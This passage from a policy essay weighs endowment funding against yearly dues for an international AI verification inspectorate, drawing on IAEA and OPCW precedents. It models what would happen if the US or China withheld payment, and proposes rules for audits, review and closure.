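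Members of existing inspectorates do not always pay their dues, even though they are obliged to. The EU told the IAEA's board that members had still not paid €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, and called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. When the OPCW adopted its 2026 budget, 32 of its 193 members were in arrears, and the members reminded each other to pay in full and "without conditions".

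Members that pay on time can also weaken an inspectorate by freezing its budget. The freeze on the IAEA's budget for 2026 and 2027 removed €51 million that the agency had sought to cover higher prices. The CTBTO has a similar freeze, and the EU has expressed concern about its effect on the upkeep of the monitoring system. An endowment that earned its expected real return would have covered the price rises without a vote.

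A secure income would also help the body recruit. An engineer who leaves an AI company for an inspectorate takes a risk, and a body that cannot guarantee next year's salary will have trouble hiring engineers who have better offers.

### The case that pressure only moves

A government that knows it will lose its yearly leverage has a strong incentive to demand concessions before it contributes. It could withhold its $1.65 billion until the other governments accepted a narrower mandate, fewer inspections or a veto. The US Congress attached a condition even to the IMF's gold sales, which cost American taxpayers nothing, and it would probably ask for more in return for cash. The concessions could last as long as the endowment, whereas a body funded by yearly dues might be able to reverse them under a friendlier government.

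Governments would next have a chance to attach conditions when the body's costs outgrew its endowment income. If a $300 million budget grew by 2% a year above inflation, it would reach $366 million after ten years, but an endowment built for constant costs would still provide only $300 million. The body would then be asking the same governments for the missing $66 million, which is as much as the United States would have contributed to the original budget under yearly dues.

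States would keep their power over appointments. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council appoints the technical body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the director-general at any time. A director-general who wanted a second term would have a reason not to offend either government. A single seven-year term, with removal only for serious misconduct, would reduce this pressure, although the founders would still fight over the first appointment.

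Access to sites may matter most. Under the same draft, the council must approve challenge inspections, which are visits to places where someone suspects a violation, by consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. No endowment, however large, would get inspectors into a site if a state refused them access. The IAEA (2026) reported to its board that it stopped all in-field verification in Iran in February 2026. Its verification budget that year was the same as the year before.

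These serious objections show that the treaty's voting rules matter more than its funding. But pressure through appointments or access is also easier for others to see. Refusing an inspection gives every other member reason to suspect that a state has something to hide, while they can infer very little from a late payment, since dozens of governments pay late for ordinary reasons. If a state could no longer apply pressure by paying late, it would have to do so more visibly, and it might decide against it.

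### If the United States or China stops paying in year five

Suppose the body spends $300 million a year in constant prices and one of its main contributors stops paying in the fifth year. The dues could follow OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) or be split equally between two payers, which the draft treaty would allow.

| Funding | Yearly loss if the US stops, on the OPCW's scale | Yearly loss if one of two equal payers stops |
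|---|---|---|
| Yearly dues | $66 million (22%) | $150 million (50%) |
| Half endowment, half dues | $33 million (11%) | $75 million (25%) |
| Full endowment, already paid | None | None |

If China stopped paying instead, the losses on the OPCW's scale would be slightly smaller, at about $61 million with yearly dues and $30 million with a half endowment.

#### Yearly dues

The OPCW aims to keep €8–9 million in its working capital fund, about a tenth of its yearly budget. For the AI verification body, a reserve of the same relative size would be $31 million, which would cover the missing American money for less than six months. The other members could then pay 28% more, or the body could cut its work. If it cut only staff, who cost $200,000 each, it would lose 330 people. Cutting work is a realistic outcome, since the OPCW plans to pause operations in December 2026.

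If there were two equal payers and one stopped paying, the same reserve would last about ten weeks. Even if the other were willing to cover the gap, an inspectorate paid for entirely by China would have little credibility in the United States, and vice versa.

#### A half endowment

A $3.75 billion endowment would provide $150 million a year and leave members to pay the other half of the budget. The reserve would then cover the missing American dues for most of a year. If the rules allowed it, the body could also replace those dues by drawing an extra $33 million a year from its capital, which would exhaust the endowment after about 44 years at a 4% return. If both the United States and China stopped paying their shares on the OPCW's scale, the endowment would last about 31 years. With only two payers, it would last about 28 years if one stopped paying and 18 if both did.

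The half endowment would give much of the protection of a full one for half the capital, as long as the body could spend principal in an emergency. A government would gain little by withholding contributions from a body that could outlast several later governments. The founding agreement should define an emergency precisely, for example as a contribution more than twelve months late. Otherwise members might call on the endowment whenever they wanted to pay less.

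#### A full endowment

Once the founders have paid all the capital, a contributor has nothing left to withhold. But if they pay in instalments, an endowed body is as exposed to withholding as any other until the last payment arrives. If the United States promised its $1.65 billion in ten equal annual payments and stopped after four, the endowment would be missing $990 million. The rest would support about $260 million a year, and less after counting lost returns.

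A full endowment also has its own risk in the fifth year. If markets fell by 30% and did not recover, a payout based on a three-year average would gradually drop to $210 million. The loss of $90 million a year would be greater than the loss of all American dues. Members might make up the difference, but they would not have to unless the founding agreement required it.

The contributor could also retaliate by withdrawing from the agreement, refusing visas to inspectors or using sanctions to block the endowment's custodian. If it left, it might demand its capital back. The Shanghai agreement requires a year's notice for withdrawal and keeps a departing member liable for what it already owes, according to Magliveras. An endowed body would also need a rule that a state that leaves can never reclaim its founding payments. The inspectors would then still have a budget to monitor the country from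 outside, through chip sales, satellite images and informants.

### Keeping the body accountable

Governments withhold money for legitimate reasons as well as to protect wrongdoing. Voters expect their parliaments to decide how to spend taxes, and an international body can become wasteful, exceed its mandate or keep using a method that no longer works. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could make their verification scheme less effective. An endowed inspectorate could keep spending $300 million a year on counting chips after developers had learned to train dangerous models with few chips.

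UNOPS, whose clients took little interest in its surplus, lost $58.8 million. An AI verification body would have much more money and would keep many of its findings secret, so outsiders would have more trouble noticing a similar failure.

Budget pressure produces some savings. The IAEA identified €4.4 million of efficiencies for 2026–2027 while its members were holding its budget down. But that is only about 0.5 per cent of its operating budget for the two years, and the agency lost more than ten times as much to inflation. Withholding contributions is a crude way to demand better management, because it stops good inspections along with wasteful ones. It also gives the largest contributors a check that poorer members do not have.

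Members can supervise an inspectorate without controlling its total income. India (2025) complained that the OPCW planned only 210 chemical industry inspections for 2026, down from the 241 that had been normal before the pandemic. The members approved a return to 241 in 2027. India could make this complaint because the OPCW publishes the number of inspections, which anyone can compare with the previous year's. An endowed AI body could let its members set such targets and approve how money is divided between inspections, testing and administration, while a fixed formula determined the total.

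Independent auditors should examine the body's accounts, its contracts and how it chooses its sites. They could not publish everything, but members could appoint a few people with security clearance to read the full reports. The auditors should not depend on the director for their fees or reappointment.

A review every five years could check whether the inspections still detect the violations that matter. If the payout stopped until members agreed to renew it, one large state could close the body by refusing, and that threat would return every five years instead of every year. To avoid this, the payout could continue unless a large majority voted to change it. Members who wanted a change would then have to persuade the others that something was wrong.

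The rules for closing the body need the same care. The founders could require votes from two-thirds of the members, who must together have provided at least half of the capital. With 22% and 20.2% of the capital, neither the United States nor China could close the body or block its closure alone, and the two together could not close it without support from other members. This rule would not work if the body had only two funders, because each would provide half the capital and could insist on a veto.

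It would also matter where the money went if the body closed. When the OPCW set up a fund for its mission in Syria, its members decided that any remaining balance would return to them unless they agreed on another use. This is sensible for a small temporary fund. With a $7.5 billion endowment, the same rule would give the United States a reason to vote for closure, since its share would be about $1.65 billion. The founding agreement could instead send the remaining capital to another international purpose, such as AI safety research or public health, so that no government could profit from ending inspections.

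These rules would leave a broad majority with more control than any one contributor. Some governments will object to that, and a finance minister could fairly ask why a country should give up its say over money it has not yet spent. For them, the more natural compromise is a half endowment, which could permanently pay for a core of inspectors while members still voted each year on laboratories, computing and any expansion.
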